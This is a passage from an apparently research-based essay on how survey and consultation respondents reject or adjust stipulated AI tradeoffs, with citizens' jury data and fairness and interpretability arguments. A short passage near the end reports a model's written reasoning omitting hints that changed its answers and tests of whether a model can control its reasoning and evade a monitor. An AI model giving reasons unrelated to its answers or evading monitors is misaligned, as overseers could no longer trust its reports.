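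The reasons people gave in the shock experiments are more relevant to whether respondents accept stipulated facts. Some thought that two people would find the pain easier to bear because they had each other. When participants faced the choice a second time, about a third switched, mostly to spread the pain more evenly. The researchers meant the choice to be between one person's pain and two people's, but many participants also considered how the pain would feel in company and who had already suffered. As Weber warned, details that a scenario leaves out can affect people's answers.

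### Self-driving cars that could simply brake

Studies of self-driving cars are more relevant to assumed technical advances, because respondents can avoid the dilemma by assuming that the car will brake in time. The best known is the Moral Machine, a website that collected millions of judgments about whom a car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Its creators admitted that the scenarios were technologically unrealistic, because the car recognised everyone and predicted who would die with complete certainty.

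Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues (2019), in *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?*, made the outcomes uncertain in two studies with 1,638 people. A car could stay in its lane, where it might hit a pedestrian, or swerve and perhaps hit a bystander. According to a summary in *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021), when the risk to the bystander was unknown, people preferred the car to stay in its lane even if it had an 80% chance of hitting the pedestrian. Tolmeijer, Arpatzoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, report that people preferred the car to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop, whether or not this would do the most good.

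Some of these people may have expected the brakes to work better than the stated 80% risk implied. Others may have thought it wrong to steer towards a bystander, or wanted to avoid a danger of unknown size. All of these reasons lead to the same choice, so the choice doesn't show whether they believed the figure.

Since then, some researchers have ruled out braking in advance. Participants in *Humans, machines, and double standards?* read that "neither timely braking nor evasive action is possible." Tolmeijer and colleagues designed their scenarios so that the car could not make an emergency stop, because earlier respondents had tended to prefer one. Ruling out braking keeps attention on whom the car should hit, but it prevents researchers from counting how many people would have suggested braking unprompted, and participants may still believe that braking would help.

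Tolmeijer and colleagues gave their 406 participants a "no preference" option, which participants chose in 18.9% of 3,158 judgments. Some may have disbelieved the scenario, but others may have been indifferent or unwilling to choose a victim. No feature of the scenarios predicted this choice.

In Shou and Song's car dilemma, some respondents had a third option, which was to turn the truck to the right and keep braking, so that nobody died. Of those who could choose it, 87% did. This is unsurprising, since it was plainly the best option, but it suggests that a respondent who privately believes the brakes will work has little reason to think about the other two.

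### How doubts change estimates of what people would pay

Economists have done more than psychologists to measure how much such doubts matter. To value benefits that have no market price, such as cleaner water or a lower risk of disease, they describe a programme that would provide the benefit and ask people whether they would pay a given amount for it. The answers can influence whether a government adopts the programme, so economists need to know what people thought they would be paying for.

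Scenario rejection means refusing or disbelieving the facts of a hypothetical question, openly or silently. Cameron, DeShazo and Johnson (2009), in *Scenario Adjustment in Stated Preference Research*, use the term more narrowly, for dismissing the scenario altogether, often by choosing no programme. They call it scenario adjustment when someone answers the question but replaces a stated fact with one that seems more plausible. Owen adjusts the scenario when he votes for system C because he expects it to come with explanations. Adjustment is harder to detect than rejection because the answer looks normal.

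Cameron and colleagues studied how respondents adjust the facts they are given, using an internet survey of US adults. Respondents made five choices, each among two health programmes and no programme. Each programme provided a blood test and any treatment the test called for, and reduced the risk of a particular illness. The survey stated the monthly cost and the age at which the illness would otherwise begin. After each choice, respondents said when they thought they would begin to value the benefits of each programme highly. They could pick a range, such as 11 to 20 years from now, or say they would never benefit.

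Cameron and colleagues counted respondents as accepting the stated time if the range they chose included it. Respondents usually did not accept it. They answered "never" for 1,156 of the 15,040 programmes. Of the other 13,884, they accepted the stated time for 4,133 (30%), expected the benefit sooner for 8,209 (59%) and expected it later for 1,542 (11%).

This probably overstates the disbelief. A person can value protection against a heart attack immediately, because it relieves worry, and still accept that the heart attack would not come for 20 years. Cameron and colleagues treated the question as equivalent to asking when the benefits would start, though they concede it may not have been ideal.

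To correct for adjustment, they let the estimated preferences vary with respondents' answers about timing. They then calculated what the preferences would have been if everyone had accepted the stated times. The table shows the results for a 30-year-old who earns $42,000 a year and could reduce the risk of sudden death by one in a million.

| When the risk would arise | Estimated willingness to pay, uncorrected | Corrected for adjustment |
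|---|---|---|
| Now | $4.26 | $5.74 |
| In 20 years | $4.35 | $1.42 |

The uncorrected figures suggest that this person would pay about as much to avoid a death 20 years away as one that could happen now. A likely reason is that many respondents who agreed to pay for a distant benefit expected it much sooner. After the correction, the distant benefit is worth only a quarter as much as the immediate one.

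If a million such people each paid $4.35 to reduce their risk by one in a million, they would together pay $4.35 million and could expect to prevent one death. With the corrected figure, they would pay $1.42 million. Suppose a government is considering a programme that costs $3 million for each death it prevents in 20 years' time. The programme passes a cost-benefit test with the first figure and fails with the second, even though the respondents' choices are the same.

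The correction for distant risks is large compared with the statistical uncertainty. The 90% range is $2.97 to $6.04 before the correction and $0.55 to $2.28 after it. The two ranges overlap heavily for immediate risks, and Cameron and colleagues had to extrapolate those estimates because every illness in the survey was at least a year away.

They also acknowledge a deeper weakness in the method. People's statements about timing may depend partly on how much they want the programme. Someone who dislikes the price may say that the programme would never benefit them, and the correction would then treat a preference as a belief.

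Other surveys have asked about beliefs that are closer to assuming a technical advance. Cameron and colleagues describe a survey on pollution off southern California that asked people whether they believed nature would recover within the stated number of years and, if not, whether recovery would take more or less time. *Valuing publicly sponsored research projects* (Burghart, Cameron and Gerdes, 2007) asked people to value research that might fail, or that private companies might make redundant. The survey stated both risks, and the analysis allowed for respondents who substituted their own estimates. A respondent who expects companies to solve the problem anyway has little reason to pay for public research, however much they want the result, and Owen's vote for system C follows the same reasoning.

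### Telling disbelief from denial

If Owen expects explanations to arrive, he may doubt the hospital's description of system C, or he may not want to choose between two things he cares about. Moral coherence, in which factual beliefs follow moral judgments, could also produce this expectation. His vote is the same in each case, but other observations can help distinguish the causes.

One test is whether people also doubt facts that support their own choice. In the hostage dilemma, participants gave James only a 40% chance of surviving if they refused to push him, although anyone who wanted refusal to look right had a reason to believe it would save him. This suggests that participants generally distrusted the gangster rather than bending the facts to favour refusal.

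Respondents may also doubt the facts they are given because of their personal circumstances. In the health survey, people who thought themselves at higher risk of an illness tended to expect the benefits of prevention earlier than the survey stated. Cameron and colleagues give the example of a man with a family history of heart disease at 50 who reads that his own will begin at 70. He has good reason to doubt the stated age and would gain nothing morally by doubting it.

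A stronger test would compare people who face a tradeoff with people who don't know about it. One group would only forecast whether accurate diagnostic systems will become explainable, and the other would read about the hospital's choice before making the same forecast. If the two groups gave similar estimates, the second group's optimism would probably reflect what people already believe about the technology. If the second group were more optimistic, the tradeoff itself might be the cause, although the description could also have given them technical clues.

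Researchers could also learn from what people do once they accept the disputed fact. Suppose engineers convince Owen that C will never explain its diagnoses. If disbelief was all that kept him from choosing A, he should now choose it, because he cares more about explanation than accuracy. If he instead suggests that the hospital could hire enough doctors to check every result, he may still be avoiding the choice. But he may also be right about the doctors, so his suggestion is stronger evidence of denial if he has no better grounds for it than he had for his earlier disbelief.

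## What public consultations on AI have found

To tell whether someone disbelieves a question's premise or is avoiding the choice, an analyst needs that person's reasons, which most polls don't record but public consultations sometimes do. In one of the most detailed examples on AI, 36 members of the British public spent five days on almost the same choice as in the hospital example, voted on it in four settings and wrote down their reasons. This is direct evidence from laypeople weighing AI systems, but the groups were small and the organisers did not set out to measure whether participants assumed technical advances.

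### The juries on accuracy and explanation

*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer et al., 2021) describes two citizens' juries of 18 people each, which met in Coventry and Manchester in early 2019. The juries had to decide whether AI systems should give an explanation "even if that results in less accurate decisions." The organisers received 451 applications, mostly through a job website, and chose jurors to match the population of England on age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment. They excluded people with expert knowledge and paid each juror £500.

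The facilitators came from the Jefferson Center, the American organisation that developed this kind of jury in the 1970s. On the first two days, one expert explained the tradeoff, another explained the law, a third argued for accuracy, and a fourth argued for explanation. The jurors then considered four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and choosing which offenders to send to a rehabilitation programme instead of prosecuting them.

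In each case the jurors chose between three imaginary systems. *Project explAIn Interim report* (2019), by the Information Commissioner's Office and The Alan Turing Institute, gives the accuracy figures. (The first regulates data protection in the UK and co-commissioned the juries. The second is the UK's national institute for data science and AI.) Systems A and C were like those in the hospital example. A was right 75% of the time and gave a full explanation, while C was right 95% of the time and gave none. System B was right 85% of the time and could show which factors mattered, but not how. The organisers picked these figures to make the choices clear and consistent, not to match the performance of real systems.

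| Setting | Votes for A | Votes for B | Votes for C | Jurors who called an explanation very or fairly important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | 0 | 5 | 31 | 10 |
| Kidney matching | 1 | 2 | 33 | 13 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 | 24 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 | 26 |

Jurors strongly favoured accuracy in the two medical settings and were much more willing to give it up in the other two. On the last day, no juror thought that AI decisions should come with an explanation in every context. So no one treated explanation as a protected value in all contexts, although some may have done so for criminal justice.

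If jurors accepted the stated figures and added up scores as in the hospital example, anyone who preferred C to A gave accuracy a weight above 0.83. On that reading, about nine in ten jurors weighted accuracy this heavily in medicine, and about a quarter did elsewhere.

The votes for B are harder to fit to the formula. B's accuracy is exactly halfway between A's and C's. If a partial explanation is worth half as much as a full one, B scores 0.85w + 0.5(1 − w), which is always the average of A's and C's scores. An average can't be higher than both numbers, so no juror should have put B first at any weight, but 20 did in recruitment.

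Perhaps the jurors thought that knowing which factors counted was worth more than half as much as a full explanation. If a partial explanation is worth 0.7, B wins at any weight between 0.75 and 0.875. Some jurors may have liked B because it was the middle option, and others may have expected its explanations to improve. Nobody asked them how much a partial explanation was worth, so the votes don't show which of these reasons applied.

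The two juries also disagreed about recruitment, even though they heard the same evidence from the same experts. In Manchester, each system got six votes, while 14 of the 18 jurors in Coventry chose B. With groups this small, the exact division of votes is weak evidence of wider public opinion. The gap between the medical settings and criminal justice is much larger and appeared in both cities.

### Jurors who wanted an explanation and voted for C

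In the kidney scenario, 13 jurors said it was very or fairly important for a patient to receive an explanation, but only three people voted for a system that gave one. At least ten jurors must therefore have thought an explanation was important and still voted for the system without one.

They may have accepted the sacrifice that the question described, deciding that a better chance of a successful transplant was worth the loss. Or, like Owen, they may have expected to get an explanation from somewhere. The organisers also asked how much it would matter, if the National Health Service (NHS) chose system C, that the system gave almost no explanation. Only four jurors said that it would matter very much or quite a lot, so at least nine of the 13 who thought explanations important were not greatly troubled by a system that lacked them.

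A juror who had accepted the tradeoff could easily give both answers, because the second question named system C, which reminded jurors of its accuracy. But a juror who expected a doctor to fill the gap could give them too.

McGrath (2021), in *Accuracy and Explainability in Artificial Intelligence*, reinterprets the juries' findings in terms of ambivalence, or being drawn in two directions at once. She adds measures, considers other forms of explanation, and argues that the findings could have been different. The kidney answers show why an analyst might want to look beyond the vote, which was 33 to 3 even though more than a third of the jurors cared about what the winning system lacked. Ambivalence is different from assuming a technical advance, because a person can care a great deal about both values and accept that one has to give way.

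### The reasons jurors gave

Jurors could write up to three reasons with each vote, for a maximum of 432 from all jurors across the four settings. Van der Veer and colleagues sorted these reasons and notes from the discussions into themes. Jurors who favoured accuracy mentioned saving lives, wasting fewer kidneys and freeing doctors for other work. Those who favoured explanation said that rejected applicants could learn from it and that people could use it to find and correct bias. Jurors also talked about fairness, who should deliver a decision and who would be responsible for a wrong one.

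None of the published themes describes jurors expecting that accurate systems will soon be able to explain their outputs. Each jury also wrote a report in its own words. Van der Veer and colleagues found that these reports closely matched the themes, but did not ask the jurors to confirm this. However, researchers report only themes that recur, so one or two jurors could have mentioned such an expectation without it appearing in the results.

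According to the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute, jurors in the medical scenarios cared most about "fixing the problem" and thought that "alternative explanations" could come later. This is the closest thing to an optimistic technical assumption, but "later" more probably meant after treatment, when a doctor could talk to the patient, than after an advance in technology.

Jurors relied on doctors in the kidney scenario too. They were comfortable with a less explainable decision, but saw it as part of a doctor's job to tell the patient and answer any questions. A doctor can explain what a transplant involves, but not why system C matched a kidney to one patient rather than another, because nobody knows. It was no mistake to want a sympathetic person to deliver the news, but any juror who expected doctors to explain the match was assuming the tradeoff away. That assumption involves no new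 technology, but it would affect the vote in the same way as Owen's forecast.

HeRC's *Citizens Juries on Explainable AI*, a project page from a health research centre in Manchester, quotes a juror who had come to recognise "the speed at which AI technology is developing." The juror was talking about AI's growing influence on people's lives, and did not suggest that AI would become easier to explain.

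Some jurors expected the opposite. A group in Manchester noted that nobody can question system C about a stroke diagnosis, "so can't improve the result." In the criminal justice scenario, a juror objected that C allowed "no learning from data." These jurors expected opacity to keep a system from improving. Like Owen, they went beyond the facts in the question, but their assumption counts against C.

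### Doubts about the 95%

Jurors' comments about accuracy are the clearest sign that they replaced a stipulated fact, which is a form of scenario adjustment. In the criminal justice scenario, one juror doubted that AI could detect "something as abstract as potential to reoffend." Another thought accuracy mattered less because the data were so subjective. A third thought system A was as accurate as a human, although the organisers had described it as less accurate than human experts.

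Such doubts can change a juror's vote without changing the juror's values. If a juror believes C is right in only 85% of criminal cases and accepts everything else in the question, C scores 0.85w and beats A only if w is above 0.91, instead of 0.83. If the juror thinks C is no better than A, at 75%, C loses at every weight below 1.

Jurors may therefore have favoured explanation in criminal justice partly because they didn't believe that AI could predict crime as well as it could read a brain scan. In recruitment, they put little weight on accuracy because they doubted that there was one best person for each job. If there isn't, it is unclear what it would mean for a system to be right 95% of the time. But these doubts probably don't explain the whole difference between the settings, because jurors also had reasons that hold even if the figures are correct, such as the chance for an offender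 to learn what to change. Nobody asked jurors to estimate the accuracy themselves, so the size of the effect is unknown.

### How the organisers' choices may have mattered

Before choosing the jurors, the organisers asked candidates how comfortable they would be with automating more decisions as automated systems become more accurate and consistent. Of the 36 people chosen, 23 were not comfortable. The organisers took the question from a national survey and used it to make sure that the juries had a typical range of views. Its wording also implies that the technology will advance, though in accuracy rather than explanation. It probably mattered little after five days of evidence, but it is an example of how an organiser can suggest an advance without meaning to.

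ICO and The Alan Turing Institute knew that some experts considered the tradeoff in the three systems artificial. They kept it to simplify matters, to give jurors clear distinctions, and to get opinions on highly accurate but opaque systems, which were arguably rare in 2019 but might soon become more common. They acknowledge that they may have overemphasised accuracy and that they left out information about robustness. As a result, jurors may have trusted the accurate system too much.

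Some professionals who discussed the results with the ICO thought the questions encouraged jurors to imagine being among the majority who get a correct decision. Out of 1,000 patients, system C would misdiagnose 50, and nobody could tell them why. System A would misdiagnose 250, but each of them could learn how the error happened. A juror who imagines being one of the 50 may feel the lack of an explanation more strongly than one who compares accuracy rates of 95% and 75%. But because A misdiagnoses five times as many people, imagining being misdiagnosed might not reverse the vote.

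The witnesses also differed between scenarios. For the medical scenarios, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a person who supports stroke survivors. For the other two, they heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems rather than be subject to them. Van der Veer and colleagues accept that this may have affected how jurors made the tradeoff. A patient waiting for a kidney makes the value of a good match vivid, but the juries heard from no rejected job applicant who could show as vividly why an explanation matters.

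### A dialogue that asked for hopes and conditions

Many consultations don't ask people to choose. Between November 2025 and May 2026, the University of Cambridge's AI programme, ai@cam, ran a dialogue on the use of AI by local councils. In the first stage, 95 Cambridgeshire residents discussed invented examples online for five days, and 29 of them then met for a workshop (ai@cam, *Public dialogue on AI in local government*). In the second stage, 26 residents returned to discuss six real projects with the people developing them (ai@cam, *AI in Local Government*, 2026).

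The questions behind the dialogue were about people's hopes and worries, their conditions and red lines, and what would bring AI into line with public needs. None asked participants to choose between two values, so they could ask for everything they cared about. The resulting framework calls for measurable improvements in services, protection for jobs, easy access to a human being, strong data security and a small environmental footprint. A council might not be able to afford all of these. Many participants knew this and worried that councils short of money could not pay for good enough security.

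In one of the dialogue's few statements about tradeoffs, some participants said they might accept less accuracy in exchange for speed, as long as humans checked the results. Checking would reduce the loss of accuracy, but it takes time, so some of the speed would be lost. To find out how much accuracy these participants would give up, a facilitator would have to ask how many errors they would accept if nobody had time to check.

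Participants challenged the supposed tradeoff between efficiency and jobs much more directly. Many did not accept that job losses or tight budgets were inevitable. One asked, "Why always accept there's not enough money?" They suggested that councils could hire more people, move staff to front-line services when AI saved time, and create new jobs monitoring and auditing AI systems.

Participants rejected this tradeoff by proposing political and managerial solutions rather than by expecting a technical advance. They may have been right about those solutions, since governments do decide how much money councils get. Their answers still pose a similar problem for anyone trying to measure values, because a resident who expects savings to pay for new jobs has not said what should happen if a council can keep either the service or the staff.

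### Progress as a condition

Participants had found chatbots frustrating, and the dominant view in the first stage was that AI was not yet effective enough to be a caller's first point of contact with the council. By the second stage they were more optimistic about how well AI could work, because they had seen the tools improve quickly.

But they wanted councils to use such systems widely only after the systems had proved reliable. Owen, by contrast, chooses system C today because he expects it to be able to explain itself later. Someone who made that ability a condition would keep system A until C had it, and their answer would show what they prefer under present conditions.

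Expecting a technical advance can even make a tradeoff clearer. One participant predicted that an American company would eventually offer councils a "better and cheaper" system, and wanted rules in place beforehand to keep council data away from it. The participant had therefore identified what they would give up to protect the data, which was a better service at a lower price.

### Pessimism about technology

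In several of the six projects, participants were more pessimistic than the developers. Many thought all AI resembled ChatGPT, so they expected every system to use a lot of energy and water and to invent false answers. One project, MAPLE, helps planning staff convert applicants' maps into digital form. Participants were surprised to learn that a small team could run it and that it used little energy.

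Before they learned this, participants saw a conflict between faster planning decisions and the environment. If the developers were right, that conflict was quite small. Someone who rejected MAPLE because of it would have seemed to care more about the environment, or less about planning delays, than they did. An analyst who looked only for optimistic technical assumptions would miss this pessimistic one.

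A technical solution also did not always resolve participants' concerns. Another project uses cameras on bin lorries to find illegally dumped rubbish, and automatically blurs faces and number plates. Several participants still worried about surveillance and asked who could see the footage. They may have doubted that the blurring would work, or they may have objected to councils filming people without consent at all, which better technology would not resolve.

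When discussing the housing projects, participants often pointed to shortages that software could not fix. One system predicts which council homes will need repairs, and a participant asked how a council already struggling with repairs would manage to do them in advance. Another system would help people apply for social housing, and a participant said it would not make "a blind bit of difference" to how long they waited. These participants did not expect AI to provide more repair workers or homes, or to remove the hard choices about housing.

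### How often people assume an advance

Neither consultation gives a figure for how often people make optimistic technical assumptions. ai@cam mostly attributes opinions to "some," "several" or "many" participants. Van der Veer and colleagues report vote counts but not how many jurors gave each reason.

Even if a review of every remark by the 36 jurors found none that assumed a technical advance, some people in the wider population might still make that assumption. If 8% of people made it and always mentioned it, a random group of 36 would include none of them about one time in 20. The jurors also volunteered, so they were not a random sample.

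A more serious problem is that people often don't state their assumptions. If Owen had been on the jury, he might have written "C is more accurate" as his reason, and Marta would have written the same, so their reasons would look as similar as their votes. In the health survey, Cameron and colleagues had to ask about the stated times to discover that people had replaced them. A list of reasons that doesn't mention future technology is therefore weak evidence that nobody was counting on it.

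Surveys that force a choice have the same weakness, but they are still more informative than questions that mention no cost. Van der Veer and colleagues compare their results with a survey in which 88% of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI. The physicians did not have to give up any accuracy for it, which may partly explain why they seemed to disagree so sharply with the jurors. (Physicians are also accountable for their decisions, and so have a reason of their own to want explanations.)

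These consultations suggest at most that people seldom volunteer the idea that technology will remove a conflict, or that researchers seldom report it when they do. Participants more often doubt that a system works as well as described, or propose solving the problem with people and money. It is unknown how many assume a technical advance without saying so.

### Experts who reject the choice

In March 2019, the ICO and the Turing discussed the juries' results with three groups of professionals, one of data scientists and researchers, one of senior executives, and one of data protection officers, lawyers and consultants. Of the participants, 43 came from private organisations, nine from the public sector, and five from charities and similar bodies.

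Some of these professionals called the choice between accuracy and explanation a false one, because even highly accurate systems can be explained, though they are harder to explain. Executives said that some organisations used technical obstacles as an excuse, and that the real barriers were cost and staff time. The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute concluded that the professionals generally did not see technical feasibility as a problem.

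They meant methods that already existed, so they were claiming that the jurors had missed a real third option. Whether they were right depends on how good those explanations are. But their argument about cost doesn't remove the need to choose, because a hospital that pays more for an accurate system with explanations has less to spend on other things. Several jurors had noticed this, and mentioned saving money and time as a reason to do without explanations.

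Experts may also have an interest in denying a tradeoff. A company that sells an accurate but opaque system would like its customers to believe that they are giving nothing up. There is no evidence that this influenced anyone in the three groups, but being an expert doesn't guarantee being disinterested. Anthis and colleagues (2026) interviewed 57 AI professionals and also found some who rejected the word "sacrifice." A person can reject that word because they expect a technical solution, already know of one, or think the loss is too small to be called a sacrifice.

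Professionals can also be reluctant to accept a tradeoff. In the British project, the explicit objections to the choice came from professionals, while the jurors mostly accepted the choice as presented and voted. This does not show that jurors are less inclined to object, because they had heard an expert explain the tradeoff and then had to pick one of three systems, whereas the professionals were free to criticise the exercise.

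## Checking that the tradeoff is real

Some of the professionals who discussed the British juries' votes believed that the jurors had never needed to choose between accuracy and explanation. Anyone who designs a consultation should investigate such objections before writing a question. If a hospital can already buy a system that offers both, the organisers would be asking people to give something up for no reason. If it can't, the organisers still need to know whether such a system could arrive and how soon, since some respondents will assume that it will. The evidence on this comes from proofs, arguments about how systems work and companies' accounts of their own decisions. It helps to show which lay beliefs about a conflict could be right, but it doesn't show which of them laypeople hold.

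### Where conflicts come from

A conflict can follow from mathematics, as when no design could satisfy two contradictory definitions of fairness. It can come from scarcity, as when two patients need a hospital's only kidney. Or it can reflect the limits of current engineering, when nobody has yet built a system that does both things well but nothing is known to rule one out.

| Source of the conflict | Example | What an advance could change | By when |
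|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Two definitions of fairness in predicting crime | How much the conflict matters, but not whether it exists | Never completely, outside special cases |
| Scarcity | Two patients who need the same kidney | How much good each kidney does | Depends on donors, staff and budgets more than on software |
| Engineering | An accurate system that can't explain its diagnoses | Possibly the whole conflict | Uncertain, so witnesses should give probabilities for particular dates |

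Many real conflicts have more than one source. An accurate system that explains itself may exist, for instance, but cost too much.

### Two kinds of fairness

American courts have used a tool called COMPAS to estimate how likely defendants are to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally likely to be correct for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both findings were true and that the second led to the first, because the two groups reoffended at different rates.

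Her argument uses four quantities for each group:

- b is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people with a high-risk rating who do reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates as low risk.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who don't reoffend but whom the tool rates as high risk.

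They are related by the formula

FPR = b/(1 − b) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The formula is just a way of counting people. In a group of 1,000 defendants where half reoffend, b is 0.5. If the FNR is 0.3, the tool flags 350 of the 500 reoffenders. If the PPV is 0.8, those 350 make up 80% of everyone rated high-risk, so the tool also flags about 88 of the 500 people who won't reoffend, or 17.5%.

Now suppose a group of 1,000 defendants has a base rate of 0.2, with the same PPV and FNR. The tool catches 140 of the 200 reoffenders and wrongly flags 35 of the other 800 people, or 4.4%. A high-risk rating is equally reliable in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders. But a person who won't reoffend is four times as likely to be rated high-risk in the group with the higher base rate.

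Better prediction helps, as these figures show for an FNR of 0.3:

| PPV in both groups | FPR when b = 0.5 | FPR when b = 0.2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 17.5% | 4.4% | 13.1 points |
| 0.95 | 3.7% | 0.9% | 2.8 points |

The ratio remains four to one because b/(1 − b) is 1 in one group and 0.25 in the other, whatever the PPV. But the tool now wrongly flags about 18 people per thousand in one group and 7 in the other, down from 88 and 35. A respondent who expects better AI to solve the problem is therefore partly right, since far fewer people would suffer from it. Whether the remaining difference is acceptable is still a question about values.

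A designer who wants equal false positive rates has to give something up. Suppose the tool had an FPR of 17.5% and an FNR of 30% in both groups. In the group with the lower base rate, it would wrongly flag 140 people and correctly flag 140, so a high-risk rating would be right only half the time, compared with 80% in the other group. Alternatively, the designer could keep high-risk ratings equally reliable and bring both false positive rates to 4.4%. The tool would then catch only 17.5% of reoffenders in the group with the higher base rate, instead of 70%. A consultation on fairness could ask people to choose between outcomes like these.

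In the COMPAS data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. With equal PPV and FNR, the formula gives a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. The actual ratio was larger, partly because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of black reoffenders. Some critics said ProPublica had set the threshold for "high risk" too low, but Chouldechova also found large differences at the higher threshold they preferred.

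Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for tools that give each person a probability. They considered three conditions. The first is that a score means the same in both groups, so that about 30% of the people with a score of 30% reoffend in each group. The second is that people who don't reoffend get the same average score in both groups. The third is the same condition for people who do reoffend.

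Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a tool can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. A tool can come close to meeting them only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The result applies to human judges as much as to software. A tool can also meet the conditions without being useful, since giving everyone the same score meets them when the base rates are equal.

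Their proof assumes that the tool has the true probability of reoffending for every combination of facts it uses, so a better algorithm with the same facts can't remove the conflict. New facts about each defendant could make predictions closer to perfect, but collecting them might reduce defendants' privacy. The base rates could also converge if social conditions changed. And because Kleinberg and colleagues describe reoffending as a future arrest, a change in how the police make arrests could alter the recorded rates even if people's behaviour stayed the same.

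### What better software can't supply

Improvements in AI can get more use out of a scarce resource without ending the scarcity. Suppose 150 patients need a kidney and donors provide 100. If a better matching system raises successful transplants from 80 to 95, that is a large gain, but 50 patients still get no kidney. The hospital has to decide whether to prioritize the sickest patients, those who have waited longest, or those who would benefit most.

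Better prediction may even make that decision harder. Doctors who can't tell who would benefit most may give each kidney to the patient who has waited longest and feel that they have treated everyone equally. If a new system can predict that one patient would gain twelve years of life and another three, they have to decide whether that difference should affect who gets the kidney.

More donors would ease the organ shortage, and artificial organs might too, but neither depends on how well the matching system works. A witness asked about progress in AI may therefore give a correct answer that has little to do with the conflict. The same applies to council housing. A Cambridgeshire resident recognised this, saying that application software would make no difference to waiting times.

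Shortages of money are different because someone has usually decided how much to spend. A government can raise a council's budget next year, whereas a new doctor takes many years to train. Organisers should therefore find out who set the limit and whether that person or body could change it. If so, organisers can still ask what a council should do with its present budget, but they should say that someone chose that budget and could change it.

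### The dispute over accuracy and explanation

Better engineering might remove the conflict between accuracy and explanation, unlike a shortage of kidneys, and some experts doubt that the conflict exists in many of the cases where people assume it. Fazelpour (2024) offers a precise criterion in *Disciplining Deliberation*. The conflict exists for a task only if no system that developers could build is both interpretable by people and almost as accurate as the best one.

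Suppose the best diagnostic system is right in 95% of cases and a hospital regards a loss of two percentage points as unimportant. The hospital has to choose between accuracy and interpretability only if every system it could interpret is right in less than 93% of cases. Requiring interpretability only removes options, so it can't raise the best score on a given set of data, but it may not lower it either. Nobody can tell whether it does without seriously looking for an interpretable system.

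Hunsicker and colleagues give the usual reason for expecting the search to fail, which is that transparent methods miss complex patterns in data. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin denied in 2019 that this is generally true of high-stakes decisions. She argued that when the data consist of meaningful facts in a table, such as a person's age and number of previous offences, simple models often perform about as well as complicated ones. In one of her examples, three rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicted arrests about as accurately as COMPAS.

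Rudin's argument is less convincing for a brain scan, which consists of millions of brightness values that mean little individually. She and others have built interpretable systems for images too, but it is harder to show that they are as accurate as the best opaque ones. The tradeoff may therefore be real for diagnosing strokes but largely avoidable for predicting reoffending. The British jurors were most willing to give up accuracy in criminal justice, where they may not have needed to.

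She also objected to adding explanations to an opaque system afterwards. If a simple explanation always matched what the system did, people could use the explanation instead of the system. Otherwise, the explanation must sometimes be wrong, and a patient can't tell when. This is a good reason to distrust simple explanations of complex systems, but not to reject them. An explanation that is right about most cases may still help a doctor notice that a system is relying on a mark on the scanner instead of the patient's brain.

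Since then, language models have made explanations easy to obtain, but the reason a chatbot gives may not be what led to its answer. Researchers at Anthropic tested this in 2025 by adding hints to test questions they gave the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet model. When a hint changed the model's answer, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

That model is several generations old and the figure may not apply to its successors, but developers still test for the problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a long chapter on how well people or software can monitor the model, with tests of whether it can control its written reasoning and evade a monitor. A model with these abilities could write convincing reasons that had little to do with its answer.

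When an expert says that accurate systems can now explain themselves, organisers should therefore ask whether a system produces an explanation and whether anyone has checked that the explanation is correct. In the hospital example, plausible paragraphs alone would not justify giving system C a score of 0.9 on explanation. Those paragraphs might be enough for patients who only want a clear account of their treatment, but they could be worse than no explanation for a patient who wants to challenge a diagnosis.

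### When measures conflict but values don't

Even when a formal conflict is real, it may not be a conflict between the things people care about. Test accuracy and interpretability are measures that people want for the sake of something else, such as correct treatment or the chance to contest a decision. Fazelpour gives three reasons to think that designers can sometimes sacrifice one measure and end up with more of both underlying values.

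A tradeoff may appear only because the measures are poor. One health system wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs and used spending on their care as a stand-in for need. But spending was an especially unreliable sign of need among Black patients, so a tool that predicts spending accurately will treat them unfairly, and making it fairer will make it look less accurate. Measuring need directly could improve both fairness and the kind of accuracy that doctors want. If organisers had asked the public how much accuracy to give up for fairness, they would have been asking about a conflict created by the choice of measure.

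Interpretability is also hard to measure well. Fazelpour cites a study in which people lost trust in a system's predictions after seeing that a simple decision tree produced them, although its simplicity was supposed to earn their trust. If patients want explanations mainly because they want safe treatment, testing a system on many groups of patients might serve them better than making it simpler.

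Another reason is that people and systems often decide together. A doctor who understands why a system reached a diagnosis may spot its mistakes, so a less accurate but interpretable system could lead to more accurate treatment. On the juries' figures, system C misdiagnoses 50 of 1,000 patients and system A misdiagnoses 250. If doctors caught none of C's mistakes and never overruled A when it was right, they would have to catch more than 200 of A's 250 mistakes, or 80%, for A to lead to fewer misdiagnoses, which seems unlikely. But if an interpretable system were right in 92% of cases, doctors would have to catch only 31 of its 80 mistakes.

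Explanations don't always help doctors. Fazelpour describes evidence that some explanations, including ones that show which parts of the data mattered most, made experts rely on the system more and check it less. So organisers can't assume that a more interpretable system will lead to better decisions, but they can ask whether anyone has tested how well doctors perform when using it.

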